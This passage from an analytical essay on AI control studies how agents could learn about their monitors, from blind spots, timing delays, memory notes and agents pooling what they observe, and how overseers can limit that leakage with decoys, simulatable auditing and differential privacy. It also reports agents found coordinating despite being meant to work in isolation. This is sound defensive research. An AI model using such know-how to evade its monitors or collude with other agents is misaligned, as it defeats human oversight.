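Success in such a game would be evidence that the model can infer rules from feedback, but it would not show that the model knows anything about any monitor. A game usually responds to every move, and the same way each time, whereas a monitor leaves most actions alone, may treat similar actions differently, and can take away the agent's access after too many attempts. The player also knows there are rules to discover, but an agent at work has a task to finish and may never think about its monitor. The score can also be hard to interpret, because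 it may depend on whether the software around the model helps it track what it has already tried.

An overseer would want to know how close a model's estimate of the threshold comes to the true value after the model has seen a given number of edits. OpenAI's case doesn't show this, because the model only had to find one action that passed. To measure it, researchers would have to set the threshold themselves and compare it with the model's estimate.

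The results for people suggest that guessing this number from behaviour is risky. The young men in Lochner's study sensibly lowered their estimates of the risk of arrest when they got away with a crime, yet those who stole cars still put it at more than four times the official rate. A model might estimate much more accurately, since it can calculate and may have read the monitor's published rules. But it could also avoid further edits without an accurate estimate, just as a driver who has had a speeding ticket may slow down without knowing what speed triggers the camera.

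## How much would this knowledge help a later attack?

An agent can benefit from watching its monitor without learning the exact suspicion threshold. Knowing which kind of action the monitor tends to miss may be enough. How much this helps depends mainly on how much worse the monitor is at catching those actions than others, and on whether the knowledge is still correct when the agent uses it.

### From the average miss rate to the worst one

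Suppose an agent could do harm in ten ways. The monitor misses nine of them 5% of the time and the tenth 60% of the time. An attacker that knows nothing about the monitor and picks one of the ten at random goes unnoticed with probability

$$\frac{9\times 0.05+0.60}{10}=10.5\%.$$

An attacker that knows about the blind spot picks the tenth way and goes unnoticed 60% of the time. The monitor hasn't changed, but the miss rate that matters to the overseer is now the worst one instead of the average.

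This knowledge can change which of two monitors is the safer choice. Suppose a second monitor misses each of the ten kinds of action 15% of the time. An overseer who tested both on a random mix of harmful actions would reject the second, because 15% is worse than 10.5%. But an attacker who knows the first monitor's blind spot can get past that monitor 60% of the time, and past the second only 15% of the time. The second monitor is the safer choice if the overseer thinks there is more than about a 9% chance that an attacker knows the first one's blind spot.

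The advantage grows if an attack takes several steps. Suppose it needs three actions of the same kind to go unnoticed, and the monitor judges each one independently. An attacker that picks a kind at random succeeds 2.2% of the time, while one that knows the monitor's blind spot succeeds 21.6% of the time. This is about a tenfold advantage, compared with sixfold for a single action.

Whether the knowledge changes what an agent does depends on what it would lose if the monitor caught it. With the penalty factor $b$ from the inspection games, an attack is worth trying if the chance of going unnoticed is more than $b$ times the chance of getting caught. For a single action, $b$ must be below 0.12 for the uninformed attacker and below 1.5 for the informed one. An agent with a penalty factor between those values would attack only if it knew about the blind spot, and an agent above 1.5 would not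 attack even then. Some blind spots are much worse. The automated check in *The Oversight Gap* caught 1.4% of one kind of data leak, and deterring an agent that knew this would take a penalty factor of about 70.

A blind spot helps an attacker only if the actions it hides are valuable enough. In this example, an attack is 12 times as likely to go unnoticed in the blind spot as elsewhere, so the attacker would do better to attack elsewhere if a success in the blind spot were worth less than a twelfth as much. An overseer should therefore weight each miss rate by the harm that kind of action could do.

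### Knowing the policy and seeing today's choice

Knowing how often a monitor misses something is different from knowing whether it is checking right now. Research on *security games* makes this distinction precise by modeling a defender who has more targets than guards and chooses at random which targets to protect. The attacker knows the probabilities, perhaps from weeks of watching, but not today's choice. If one guard tosses a coin each morning to choose between two equally valuable gates, an attacker that knows about the coin still gets in only half the time, while one that sees where the guard went gets in every time.

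The usual solution to a security game assumes that the attacker knows the probabilities of the defender's choices. If an overseer likewise plans as though the agent knows every miss rate, the overseer loses nothing more when the agent discovers one. But this planning doesn't protect against an agent that can see part of the choice the overseer made that day.

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2015) studied that situation in *Security Games with Information Leakage*. In their model, the attacker learns whether one target has a guard before deciding where to strike. Either chance or the attacker determines which target this is. They allow only one such target because watching takes substantial resources in practice.

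Their worked example has four targets and two guards. If the attacker strikes target 1 or 2, the defender gains 1 if it is guarded and loses 2 if it isn't. At targets 3 and 4, the defender gains 2 if the target is guarded and loses 1 if it isn't. Without a leak, the defender should guard targets 1 and 2 two thirds of the time each, and targets 3 and 4 one third each. The defender then breaks even on average wherever the attacker strikes. At target 1, for example, the average is $\tfrac23\times 1-\tfrac13\times 2=0$.

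Many schedules produce these percentages. In the simplest, the guards cover targets 1 and 2 on two days out of three, and targets 3 and 4 on the other days. Suppose the attacker can see whether target 1 has a guard. If it does, the other guard must be at target 2, so the attacker strikes target 3 and the defender loses 1. If it doesn't, the attacker strikes target 1 and the defender loses 2. The average loss is 4/3.

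The defender can do better with the same percentages by using all six possible pairs of targets, so that a guard at target 1 no longer gives away where the other one is. The best schedule when the leak is certain keeps one guard at target 1 permanently and moves the other among the remaining targets. The bits in this table come from the same formula as in the earlier examples:

| Schedule | Leakage | Average loss with the leak | Average loss without it |
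|---|---|---|---|
| Guards always go out in the same two pairs | 0.92 bits | 1.33 | 0 |
| Guards use all six pairs | 0.92 bits | 0.89 | 0 |
| One guard never leaves target 1 | 0 bits | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The first two schedules leak the same amount of information, because in both the attacker sees an event with a probability of two thirds. But the leak does 50% more damage under the first, which an overseer who measured only bits would miss. The third schedule leaks nothing, because the attacker always sees a guard at target 1, but it loses 0.33 even if nobody is watching. It is the best of the three only if the chance of a leak is above 3/8.

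Xu and colleagues then compared schedules in simulated games with 20 targets and 10 guards, and in a game based on data from checkpoints at Los Angeles International Airport. A leak from a single target was enough to cause the defender a large loss. The best plan for the leak still left about half of the loss seen with the traditional method in the simulated games, and 65% of it in the airport game. When the leak could come from only five of the 20 targets and the defender knew which five, the best plan removed nearly all of the loss.

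A leak makes the defender's best plan harder to compute. Without a leak, the defender needs only one number per target, the probability of guarding it. With a leak, it also has to decide how often to guard each pair of targets together, since that determines what a guard at one target reveals about the other. Some sets of pair probabilities look reasonable but don't correspond to any possible schedule. Xu and colleagues show that finding the best ones is *NP-hard* in general, which means that a fast method for this problem would also give fast methods for a large class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Their proof uses the problem of picking a fixed number of points in a network with as many links between them as possible. Small games are still manageable. With 20 targets and 10 guards, there are 184,756 ways to place the guards, and their exact method took about three minutes.

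### Why one observation reveals something about the rest

A leak from one target matters because guards are scarce, and a guard posted there can't protect another target. Xu, Dughmi and colleagues (2017) prove in *Mitigating the Curse of Correlation in Security Games by Entropy Maximization* that if a defender always uses every guard, watching a target that is guarded only on some days always reveals something about the other targets.

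In one example, two rangers patrol a reserve divided into four areas, in the morning, at noon and in the afternoon. They choose at random among three sets of routes. A poacher who watches one area in the morning can always identify an area that will have no ranger in the afternoon. If the poacher sees a ranger, only one set of routes fits, and it leaves two areas empty in the afternoon. If the poacher sees no ranger, two sets remain possible, and both leave the same area empty. Some real poachers reportedly watch rangers before they plan.

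The result applies much better to human audits than to automatic edits, which don't run out. Suppose the overseer audits two of ten agents each day, chosen at random, so each has a 20% chance. An agent that sees its own audit can infer that each of the other nine has only a 1 in 9 chance, or 11%. One that sees no audit of its own work should raise its estimate for the others to 2 in 9, or 22%. Either inference helps an attack only if the agent can pass it on to another agent.

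An overseer can also prepare for the wrong leak. In the 2017 experiments, a schedule designed for one leaking target did worse than a more random schedule when the defender was wrong about which target leaked, or when no target leaked and the attacker had tricked the defender into expecting a leak. Xu and colleagues warn that planning around an inaccurate picture of the leak can be worse than doing nothing. This concern applies to AI monitors because models sometimes rely on clues that researchers did not expect, such as the hidden tags in the testing software.

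### Seeing the choice before, after or never

An attacker that knows the defender's choice can use it to pick a better action or to interpret the result of its action more accurately. Research on *leakage games* separates these two uses. In these games, the defender and attacker each make a choice, the system produces an output, and the attacker uses the output to guess a secret. *Information Leakage Games* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2017) points out that the defender's choice may have to stay hidden even if it isn't sensitive in itself, because it helps the attacker interpret the output.

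*A Game-Theoretic Approach to Information-Flow Control via Protocol Composition* (2018) calls a choice *visible* if the attacker knows it when reading the output, and *hidden* if not. In its main example, the secret is a single 0 or 1, each equally likely. The defender picks one of two programs to process it, and the attacker picks an input. If both sides play as well as they can, the attacker's chance of guessing the secret is:

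- 100% if it sees which program the defender chose before it picks its input,
- 80% if it finds out only when it reads the output,
- 71% if it never finds out.

The attacker knows the defender's probabilities in all three cases, so the differences come only from seeing the actual choice. The paper also proves that a visible choice never leaks less than a hidden one, whatever the defender's probabilities and the attacker's input, since an attacker that sees the choice can always ignore it.

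Keeping the choice out of the record may not be enough to hide it, since the attacker might identify the program from how long it takes to run. Claude Code's two-stage review could create a similar difference in timing, because only the actions that the quick filter flags wait for the slower check. If an agent could recognise the extra delay, it would learn that the filter had flagged an action and the second stage had allowed it, which is considerably more than it would learn from seeing only that the action went through. But as with the long pause at step 40, ordinary delays would make the sign less reliable.

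These games last one round. Alvim and colleagues leave it to later work to study an attacker who watches the system repeatedly when both sides can change their choices between runs. An agent that works under a monitor for a hundred steps is in this repeated setting, so the percentages above illustrate the value of seeing a choice but don't predict how much an agent would gain.

### What limits the gain

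An agent that searched for the blind spot by trial and error would usually be caught first. Suppose it tried the ten harmful kinds of action from the first example in random order until one went unnoticed. There is a 55% chance that the monitor would catch all of its first five attempts. If the overseer revoked the agent's access after three caught attempts, the agent would get something through only 29% of the time. Some of those successes would be luck with kinds the monitor usually catches, and the agent would reach the real blind spot in only 17% of cases.

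An agent takes no such risk when it learns from ordinary work. The tidying agent proposed the deletion for a good reason and lost nothing by seeing the edit. But an agent that does only ordinary work mostly learns how the monitor treats ordinary work. If the monitor allows it to delete duplicate folders, the agent learns little about whether the monitor would catch sabotage. It would have to generalise from one to the other, and might get it wrong.

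The model may also have very few observations to generalise from. Claude Code's review blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. At that rate, if blocks were independent, about two in three hundred-step runs would finish without one. Long runs of harder work would produce more blocks, as would a stricter monitor. However, OpenAI's July 2026 case shows that a small number of observations isn't always a safeguard.

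An agent's knowledge can also go out of date, and outdated knowledge may be worse than none. Suppose the overseer switches to a monitor with the same ten miss rates but a blind spot for a different kind of action. An agent that relies on the old blind spot now goes unnoticed 5% of the time, about half as often as if it had picked at random. An agent that suspected a change would trust its knowledge less, which should make it more hesitant if it has much to lose.

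An agent has to use what it learns about a choice in the same run or soon afterwards, but what it learns about a policy stays useful for much longer. If it sees a reviewer use the last audit of the day, that information is useful until midnight. If it learns that the monitor misses a kind of action 60% of the time, that is useful for as long as the overseer keeps the monitor. Knowledge of the policy would therefore be more valuable to keep, but the agent's record of it normally disappears when the run ends.

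### How knowledge could outlast a run

The most direct way for an agent to keep what it learns about its monitor is to write it in a memory file, and a note about a refused command can be innocent. If an agent that tidies files writes "ask before deleting anything in the invoices folder" after a deletion is refused, it will do better work next time. But a later run can also infer something about the monitor from that note. An overseer who forbade such notes would probably also prevent the agent from learning what its user wants.

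A note usually contains less information than the experience behind it. The agent that wrote it may have drawn the wrong conclusion about why the monitor intervened, and a later run that reads only the conclusion can't check it. An overseer can also read the agent's notes to find out what it believes about the monitor, which is otherwise difficult to measure. This works only if the agent writes openly, which an agent with something to hide might not do.

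If several agents can read the same storage, they can pool their observations. At the 0.4% rate, a hundred runs of a hundred steps would contain about 40 blocks, while most of the individual runs would contain none. Sharing also lets one agent take the risk of testing the monitor while others benefit. If the monitor catches that agent, the overseer can withdraw its access, but others may already have read what it found. The three-attempt limit in the earlier calculation would then protect the overseer much less, unless it applied to all the agents together.

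An overseer shouldn't assume that agents are isolated just because their developer meant them to be. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that the research nonprofit METR found around 1,200 OpenAI agents working together during a set of tests. Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think* reports that these agents were supposed to operate in isolation.

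Knowledge could also pass to a later model through training, even if no agent keeps notes. Developers may train a new model on records of earlier runs. If those records include refused commands and the monitor's responses, the new model may learn which commands the monitor tends to refuse. It could then start its first run with expectations about a monitor it has never worked under.

Training that rewards finished tasks could have a similar effect even if the model knows nothing about the monitor. If a monitor operates during training and its interventions often make tasks fail, training will favour actions that the monitor lets through. Some of those will be better actions, as the developer wants, but others may be equally harmful actions that fall in the monitor's blind spot. The resulting model might avoid the monitor's attention without ever noticing an edit or inferring who made it.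 The conditions for leakage to matter would not cover this problem, because they assume an agent that reasons from what it sees.

What a model learns from old records depends on whether they show the original action as well as its replacement. If the record of step 40 shows both the deletion and the move to the archive that replaced it, a model trained on it can compare the two and learn what the monitor accepts and rejects. If the record shows only the move, the model will most likely learn that agents tidy up by moving duplicate folders to an archive.

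## How can an overseer make an edit or resample reveal less?

An agent can only keep or pass on what it has learned, so an overseer may want each intervention to reveal less. Database researchers found a way to refuse queries without revealing anything about the data. A monitor can work similarly, but it will then intervene more often than it needs to or leave some harmful actions for later review. Random interventions are easier to add, but they only slow the agent's learning.

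### Decisions the agent could have predicted

The database auditor in the earlier example revealed three secret numbers because it looked at them before deciding whether to refuse. To avoid this, Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim (2005), in *Simulatable auditing*, proposed auditors that are *simulatable*, meaning that a program with only the past queries, their answers and the new query can always predict whether the auditor will refuse. The user has the same information as that program, so the user learns nothing new about the data from a refusal.

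In the example, the user knows that three numbers add up to 15 and asks for the largest. A simulatable auditor considers every set of three numbers with that sum and refuses if the answer would disclose a number in any of them. An answer of 5 would disclose that all three are 5, so the auditor refuses whatever the real numbers are. The user can no longer conclude from the refusal that they are all 5, because the auditor would also have refused if they were 2, 6 and 7.

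The drawback is that the auditor refuses many harmless queries, including this one when the numbers are 2, 6 and 7. The problem is worse for yes-or-no data. Shmatikov points out that the total for a group always shows whether everyone in it is a "yes". An auditor that ruled out every possible disclosure would therefore have to refuse to tell researchers how many patients in a group have a disease, however large the group. Kenthapadi (2006) added a probabilistic definition of disclosure to overcome the limits of the older one. Under such a definition, an auditor could answer a query about a thousand patients, who almost certainly don't all have the disease.

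An auditor can also keep looking at the data but track what its refusals have revealed. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* describes an auditor that works out everything a refusal disclosed and considers it when judging each later query. In the example where a refusal showed that two numbers were either both near 0 or both near 100, such an auditor would also have refused the follow-up query that ruled out the high pair. Tracking disclosures only after each refusal would not have protected the three fives, because a single refusal disclosed them all.

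With a monitor, the secret is usually the rule rather than the data. The monitor's decision is therefore simulatable if the agent could have predicted it from its own record and what it already knew about the monitor. Suppose the overseer announces that the monitor will replace every deletion on the shared drive with a move to the archive. When the monitor edits the tidying agent's deletion command this way, the agent learns nothing, because it could have written the replacement itself.

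The overseer can run a private monitor alongside this public rule, as long as the private scores affect only things the agent can't observe, such as which actions a person reads later. But the private monitor can't then stop a harmful action that the public rule doesn't cover. The public rule also interferes with a lot of good work. If a run includes ten deletions and the private monitor would have stopped only one, the other nine interventions are needless.

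An overseer who would rather not publish a rule could have the lax monitor imitate the strict one. Both would then edit 60% of borderline actions, so an edit would no longer help the agent tell them apart. The simulatable auditor does something similar when it refuses to answer because answering would be dangerous for some possible data. The lax monitor would make fifty more edits per hundred borderline actions. Having the strict monitor imitate the lax one instead would reveal just as little, but it would let through fifty actions per hundred that the strict monitor would have stopped.

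Leaks do less harm to a policy that works even when everyone knows it. Das, Yu and Zhang look for such policies against fraud in areas like social services and credit in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*. They assume that the organisation commits to an audit policy and that applicants settle on whichever stable pattern of behaviour is worst for the organisation. An overseer of AI agents could make the same pessimistic assumption, although the paper's model relies on penalties, as the inspection games do.

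### Decoys disguise edits but not silence

A decoy intervention is an edit or resample that the overseer makes at random, regardless of the monitor's judgment. Suppose the overseer resamples half of all actions as decoys, and the agent can't distinguish these from genuine interventions. With the strict monitor, the agent now sees interventions on 80% of borderline actions, because half get a decoy and the monitor stops 60% of the rest. With the lax monitor, it sees them on 55%. An intervention therefore raises the agent's probability that the monitor is strict from 50% to only 59%, compared with 86% without decoys, and average leakage falls from 0.21 to 0.05 bits.

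An untouched action still lowers the agent's probability that the monitor is strict to 31%, as it did without decoys. To remain untouched, an action has to avoid both a decoy and the monitor's intervention. The chance of avoiding a decoy is one half under either monitor, so it cancels out when the agent compares the two. Decoys also reduce how much untouched actions contribute to average leakage, because they make those actions rarer.

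| Share of actions that get a decoy | Probability of "strict" after an intervention | After an untouched action | Average leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 31% | 0.21 bits |
| 20% | 71% | 31% | 0.12 bits |
| 50% | 59% | 31% | 0.05 bits |
| 80% | 53% | 31% | 0.02 bits |

The agent can make up for decoys by watching for longer. With decoys on half of all actions, it needs to see about 45 borderline actions before its best guess is as reliable as it would be after ten without decoys.

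Decoys work only if the agent can't tell them from real edits and resamples. If the monitor always edits suspicious actions and the overseer's decoys are always resamples, an agent that notices the difference can ignore the decoys. Decoys on obviously harmless actions are also mostly wasted. If the tidying agent lists a folder's contents and the command is edited or resampled, the agent can be fairly sure that this was a decoy, because neither monitor would flag a listing. The overseer could avoid much of this waste by announcing that only certain kinds of command, such as deletions, may receive decoys. It shouldn't use suspicion scores to choose which actions receive them, because the agent could then infer from a decoy that its action had looked borderline.

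Decoy resamples disrupt the agent's work less than decoy edits. A second draft of a harmless action will usually be about as good as the first, so the main burden of using decoys on half the steps of a hundred-step run is generating about fifty extra drafts. A decoy edit would replace good work with something the agent didn't choose.

To make the absence of an intervention reveal less, the overseer has to let some flagged actions through. Survey researchers use a similar method for embarrassing questions, where a coin toss decides whether the respondent answers truthfully or at random. Suppose the overseer tosses a coin for each action, letting the monitor decide whether to intervene on heads and a second toss decide on tails. Borderline actions then trigger an intervention 55% of the time under the strict monitor and 30% under the lax one. Seeing an intervention raises the model's estimate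 that the monitor is strict to 65%, and seeing none lowers it to 39%, compared with 31% without the coin tosses.

Average leakage is again about 0.05 bits, and the overseer makes half as many needless interventions as it does with decoys on half of all actions. However, a quarter of the actions the monitor flags now go through, including blatant sabotage. An overseer could accept that for minor, reversible actions, such as moving a file to the wrong folder, but hardly for anything worse.

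### An allowance that runs out

Averages can conceal a rare but revealing outcome, so an overseer may want a limit that covers every outcome. *Differential privacy* provides one. Its usual purpose is to ensure that the published results from a database would be almost as likely if any one person's record were different. For a monitor, the corresponding promise is that everything the agent can see would be almost as likely under a different setting. For any two settings $A$ and $B$ and any visible outcome $y$,

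$$e^{-\varepsilon}\le\frac{P(y\mid A)}{P(y\mid B)}\le e^{\varepsilon}$$

Bayes' rule multiplies the agent's odds by the ratio in the middle, so $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) limits how far one observation can move the agent's belief. The agent learns nothing if $\varepsilon=0$, and an agent that starts at 50% can reach at most 52.5% if $\varepsilon=0.1$.

Without decoys, an edit is six times as likely under the strict monitor as under the lax one, so $\varepsilon=\ln 6\approx 1.79$. Decoys on half of all actions reduce $\varepsilon$ to 0.81. More decoys can't reduce it further, because seeing no edit remains 2.25 times as likely under the lax monitor, and $\ln 2.25\approx 0.81$. The coin-toss method reduces $\varepsilon$ to 0.61.

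These limits add up over a run. *Composition Basics* proves that if each of $k$ observations with independent randomness can multiply the odds by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, together they can multiply them by at most $e^{\varepsilon}\times\dots\times e^{\varepsilon}=e^{k\varepsilon}$. The bound also holds if the agent chooses each action based on earlier outcomes, because each factor still compares how the two monitors would treat the same action after the same history.

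Suppose the overseer wants to guarantee that an agent starting at even odds never becomes more than 90% sure which of the two monitors it faces. A 90% probability is odds of 9 to 1, so the agent's log odds can shift by at most $\ln 9\approx 2.2$ over the whole run. If each action can shift them by up to 0.1, the guarantee holds for 21 actions. After a hundred actions, the limit on the odds is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000 to 1, which would allow the agent to become almost certain.

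To make the allowance last for a hundred actions, the overseer could use only 0.022 on each. With the coin-toss method, the monitor would then decide about 2% of cases, the rest would be left to chance, and 49% of flagged actions would go through. But an action that both monitors treat alike uses none of the allowance, so if the overseer could be sure that only five actions in the run would be borderline, it could use 0.44 on each. The monitor would then decide 38% of cases, and 31% of flagged actions would still go through.

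The allowance covers the worst case, in which every observation points to the same monitor. In practice, some observations will point to each monitor and partly cancel out. Suppose there are a hundred observations, each with two possible outcomes whose probabilities are 52.5% and 47.5% under one monitor and the reverse under the other. Each can use up 0.1, but together they would make the agent more than 90% sure of the correct monitor only about 5% of the time. An overseer who tolerates a small chance of exceeding the limit can therefore make an allowance last longer. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, work out how far the overall guarantee weakens as the number of queries grows, and construct a sequence of mechanisms that reaches their bound.

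An agent could also get around the randomness by proposing the same action repeatedly. If the overseer makes a new random decision each time, the average response gradually reveals the monitor's assessment of the action. The overseer can prevent this by storing its first decision and repeating it, so that the repeats reveal nothing new. But a harmful action that got through by chance will then get through every time, and a slightly altered action may count as new and get its own random decision.

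The overseer might want to use more of the allowance on dangerous kinds of action, where letting flagged actions through would do the most harm. *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (Burnat, 2026) models a related decision, in which a regulator divides a privacy allowance among kinds of harm. The allowance there protects the privacy of the developer under audit, not the auditor's. The developer sees how the regulator has set up the audit and shifts its safety work in response. An agent that knew which kinds of action the overseer decided on mostly at random could likewise favor those.

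### Other ways to hide an intervention

Random interventions make the signs less informative. Other measures remove the signs, or make what the agent learned less useful.

| Measure | What it hides | What may still show | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the original action and any notice | That anyone intervened | Mismatches with the agent's plans or files | After an edit, the agent works from a false record |
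| Start a fresh context | The record of the intervention | Files and memory notes | The agent loses what it knew about the task |
| Make every response equally slow | How long the check took | The intervention itself | Slower work |
| End the run | The monitor's response, from that run | Notes and shared storage that other runs can read | Unfinished work, often harmless |
| Keep human audits out of sight | How many audits remain | What the overseer does about the findings | Harm may come before the audit |
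| Change the threshold over time | Which threshold applies now | Blind spots that all the thresholds share | More harm gets through in lax periods |

Removing the traces works better for resamples than for edits, because the record stays accurate after a resample. If an overseer removes the traces of an edit, the agent plans its next steps as though it had chosen to move the folder to the archive.

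A fresh context works only if the overseer also controls what goes into it. If the agent summarises its progress after seeing the intervention, the summary may mention it. The overseer could use a summary from before step 40 or have another program write one. The agent's to-do list might still include deleting the folder. Restoring an earlier version of the shared drive would fix that, but the overseer can't take back an email the agent has already sent.

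Equal delays prevent the agent from learning anything from a long pause. *Leakage and Protocol Composition in a Game-Theoretic Perspective* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that checks a password bit by bit and stops at the first mismatch. Someone who times it can tell how much of a guess was right. Always checking the whole password would hide this but make the program very inefficient. For the tidying agent, making every step take twelve seconds instead of five would lengthen a hundred-step run from about 8 minutes to 20.

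Alvim and colleagues found a better trade-off between security and speed by choosing at random among versions of the password program. An overseer could similarly delay a random selection of ordinary steps. These delays would have the same weakness as other decoys, because they would make a long pause less informative, but a short pause would still suggest that the step had not been resampled.

If the overseer ends the run instead of editing, the agent has no later step in which to use what it might have learned. This seems sensible for blatant sabotage but wasteful for anything less clear. If each block by Claude Code's review had ended the run, about a third of harmless hundred-step runs would not have finished. An agent with a memory file may also have left notes before the run ended. In a later run, an agent that finds a half-finished task and no explanation could guess what happened.

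Keeping human audits separate from visible interventions would remove most of the advantage the inspectee gained by counting. The overseer could let the automatic monitor make all the visible interventions and have people read a random sample of finished records. If some approvals still need a person, the overseer could release all approvals at fixed times so that delays don't reveal which ones a person reviewed.

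However, an audit of a finished record can't prevent harm in that run. Shmatikov's lecture similarly distinguishes offline auditing of databases, which detects a disclosure after the fact, from online auditing, which prevents it. An overseer who keeps acting on audits will also eventually reveal something. If a reviewer finds sabotage and withdraws the agent's access, other agents that worked with that agent may notice its absence.

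Changing the threshold makes what the agent learns from each intervention go out of date, although the agent still learns just as much from each one. Suppose the overseer tosses a coin each morning to choose between a lax and a strict threshold. If the agent is 97% sure that today's threshold is the lax one, it is back to 50% by the next morning. Its borderline actions are then edited 35% of the time on average, compared with 10% if it could recognise the lax days and save those actions for them.

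As in the leakage games, choosing the threshold at random can still help if the agent finds out only afterwards which one was in use. But two thresholds on the same monitor will usually share its blind spots. The overseer would need to alternate between monitors that miss different things for the agent's knowledge of a blind spot to go out of date.

### Testing what the record gives away

An overseer can estimate leakage by training a predictor to guess the monitor's setting. The overseer randomly assigns each run a strict or a lax monitor and saves only what the agent could read, including clock times and any hidden tags. It then trains the predictor on some of these records and tests it on records from tasks the predictor hasn't seen.

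If the two monitors are equally common and the predictor is right a fraction $a$ of the time, with $a$ at least one half, the record contains at least $1-h(a)$ bits about the setting, where $h$ is the uncertainty formula from the earlier examples. From a single borderline action, a predictor can be right 75% of the time, which implies at least 0.19 bits. The actual amount in that example was 0.21 bits.

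The same test gives a minimum for $\varepsilon$. If the predictor answers "strict" for 60% of the strict monitor's runs and 10% of the lax one's, then some visible outcome is at least six times as likely under the strict monitor, so $\varepsilon$ for a run is at least $\ln 6$. Kairouz and colleagues similarly interpret differential privacy as a limit on how well any statistical test can tell two cases apart. The overseer should also check the predictor's most confident answers separately, because a few runs can reveal the whole rule even when the average accuracy is low.

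Small leaks take a lot of data to detect. With an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, a predictor could be right at most 52.5% of the time, and it takes about 1,500 test records to distinguish that from guessing with the usual 95% margin of error. The overseer also has to keep everything else the same between strict and lax runs. If all the strict runs took place in March and all the lax ones in April, the predictor could succeed by using the dates. Running both kinds side by side avoids this.

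Repeating the test with parts of the record removed would show where a leak comes from. If accuracy drops to 50% without the clock times, the overseer should address the delays before the wording of its edits. Testing on the first ten steps, then the first fifty, then the whole run would show how quickly evidence of the monitor accumulates. The predictor should also have the monitor's published rules, since the agent may already know them.

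Even if a predictor does no better than chance, the record may still be unsafe, because a more capable reader might find a sign that the predictor missed. The agent's own model is an obvious reader to include, and the overseer should word the question in several ways, because Wang and colleagues' results changed greatly with the wording. An untrusted model might have a reason to answer badly, so its failure to identify the monitor is weaker evidence than its success.

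An overseer who measures leakage from records of ordinary work may also underestimate it. Alvim and colleagues note that most research on leakage considers attackers who observe a system but don't influence it. An agent that chose its actions to learn about the monitor would get more informative responses than one that was tidying a drive. To allow for this, the overseer would need some test runs, away from real files, in which the agent is assigned to work out which monitor it has.

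## When is it better to let the model see what was changed?

Hiding an intervention often withholds useful information from a benign agent. The agent may base its plans on a false record, or repeat a mistake that nobody pointed out. An overseer may also want the agent to know that someone is checking, or to trust what its developer tells it. Only some of these reasons for openness require the overseer to mark the edit itself.

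### Planning on a false record

Suppose the user asked the tidying agent to free 50 gigabytes, and the folder "Invoices 2019 copy" takes up 12 gigabytes. If the monitor moves the folder to an archive on the same disk but the record still shows a deletion, the agent will count those 12 gigabytes as free when they aren't. It may stop too early, or start a large copy that fails for lack of space. It will also tell the user that the folder is gone.

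The overseer can prevent this by changing the record to match what happened. The agent then reads that it moved the folder, and its picture of the drive is correct. The record is now wrong only about who chose the move, but an agent that thinks it decided to archive one duplicate may archive the next thirty for consistency, and never free the space. If the user asks why the invoices are in the archive, the agent may unintentionally mislead them by making up a reason. Claude models made up reasons in Lindsey's experiment after he led them to accept a word they hadn't chosen.

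An overseer who prefers to hide edits can reply that a record can be accurate enough without mentioning the monitor. The command's result can state where the folder is and how much space is free, and the agent can list a folder before relying on what it remembers. This reply seems right for most routine work, but it is weakest when the agent has to build on its own reasons or explain them to someone. A resample avoids most of the problem because it leaves the record accurate, so accuracy is a better argument for showing edits than for showing resamples.

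### What a correction teaches

A well-meaning agent that sees an edit can stop making the mistake. If it can read that the accounts department still uses the invoices folder, it will probably ask before deleting another shared folder. If the edit is hidden, it may keep proposing similar deletions, and the monitor must catch each one. If the monitor misses 5% of such deletions, independently, and the agent proposes ten more, the probability that at least one gets through is $1-0.95^{10}$, or about 40%.

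However, a model that isn't well-meaning can learn from the same correction that the monitor catches deletions in shared folders. The overseer can limit this by explaining the mistake in terms of the task ("the accounts department uses this folder") and leaving out the suspicion score. But even a carefully worded correction reveals what the monitor catches, which the agent couldn't learn from a rule alone. An agent that broke ten rules and was corrected for nine would have good reason to think that the tenth isn't enforced.

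Giving the agent all the rules at the start would avoid that and prevent some mistakes. It can't replace every correction, because nobody can list in advance every folder another department might need.

Whether visible corrections are worth the information they leak depends largely on how much damage the agent could do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that visible corrections save a person five minutes per run, that the overseer expects 10,000 runs, and that there is a 1% chance that the model would misuse what it learned. The expected saving is about 825 hours of work. Hiding the corrections is better only if that misuse would add more than 82,500 hours' worth of damage. An agent that runs a bank's payment system might do that much damage, but one that tidies a single company's backed-up shared drive could hardly do so.

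The 1% in this calculation is the chance that the model would misuse the corrections, not the chance that any single run goes wrong. If the model would misuse them, all of its copies probably would, so the overseer shouldn't expect a small, steady loss that shows up early. Most likely nothing bad happens in any run, but otherwise many runs go wrong.

### Announced crackdowns

Enforcement that nobody perceives can't deter anyone. But people can know that enforcement exists without knowing where it is, and economists have studied how much it pays to reveal. Lazear (2004), in *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test*, considers a road of $Z$ miles with $G$ police officers, each of whom can watch one mile. Speeding is worth $V$ per mile to a driver, and the fine is $K$. If the officers' positions are secret and random, a driver who speeds expects to pay $KG/Z$ per mile. It is then better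 to announce the positions when

$$\frac{KG}{Z}<V<K.$$

Suppose the road is 100 miles long, speeding is worth $30 a mile to drivers, and the fine is $100. If 20 officers each watch one mile in secret, the expected fine is $20 a mile, so everyone speeds everywhere. If the police announce the positions, drivers obey the limit on those 20 miles. With 40 officers, the expected fine is $40 a mile, so secrecy makes drivers slow down on the whole road, whereas an announcement would let them speed on the other 60 miles. Secrecy becomes the better policy above 30 officers, when the expected fine exceeds the value of speeding.

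Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010), in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, reach a similar conclusion for people who differ in how tempted they are. In their example, 50 of 100 citizens would never commit a crime, and the other 50 would unless they were certain of getting caught. The police can check 50 people but can't tell the two kinds apart. If they check at random, everyone faces a 50% risk and all 50 tempted citizens offend. Half of each kind has brown eyes and half has blue. If the police announce that they will check every brown-eyed citizen and no one else, only the 25 tempted citizens with blue eyes offend, so the same number of checks halves crime.

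Everyone in this example judges the risk correctly. Eeckhout and colleagues show that crackdowns can work without a bluff, although some criminologists explain them as one that makes people overestimate the risk afterwards. They also prove that the police never need more than two groups to minimise crime, however temptation varies in the population. The police must tell people which group they are in, and people must not be able to switch groups easily.

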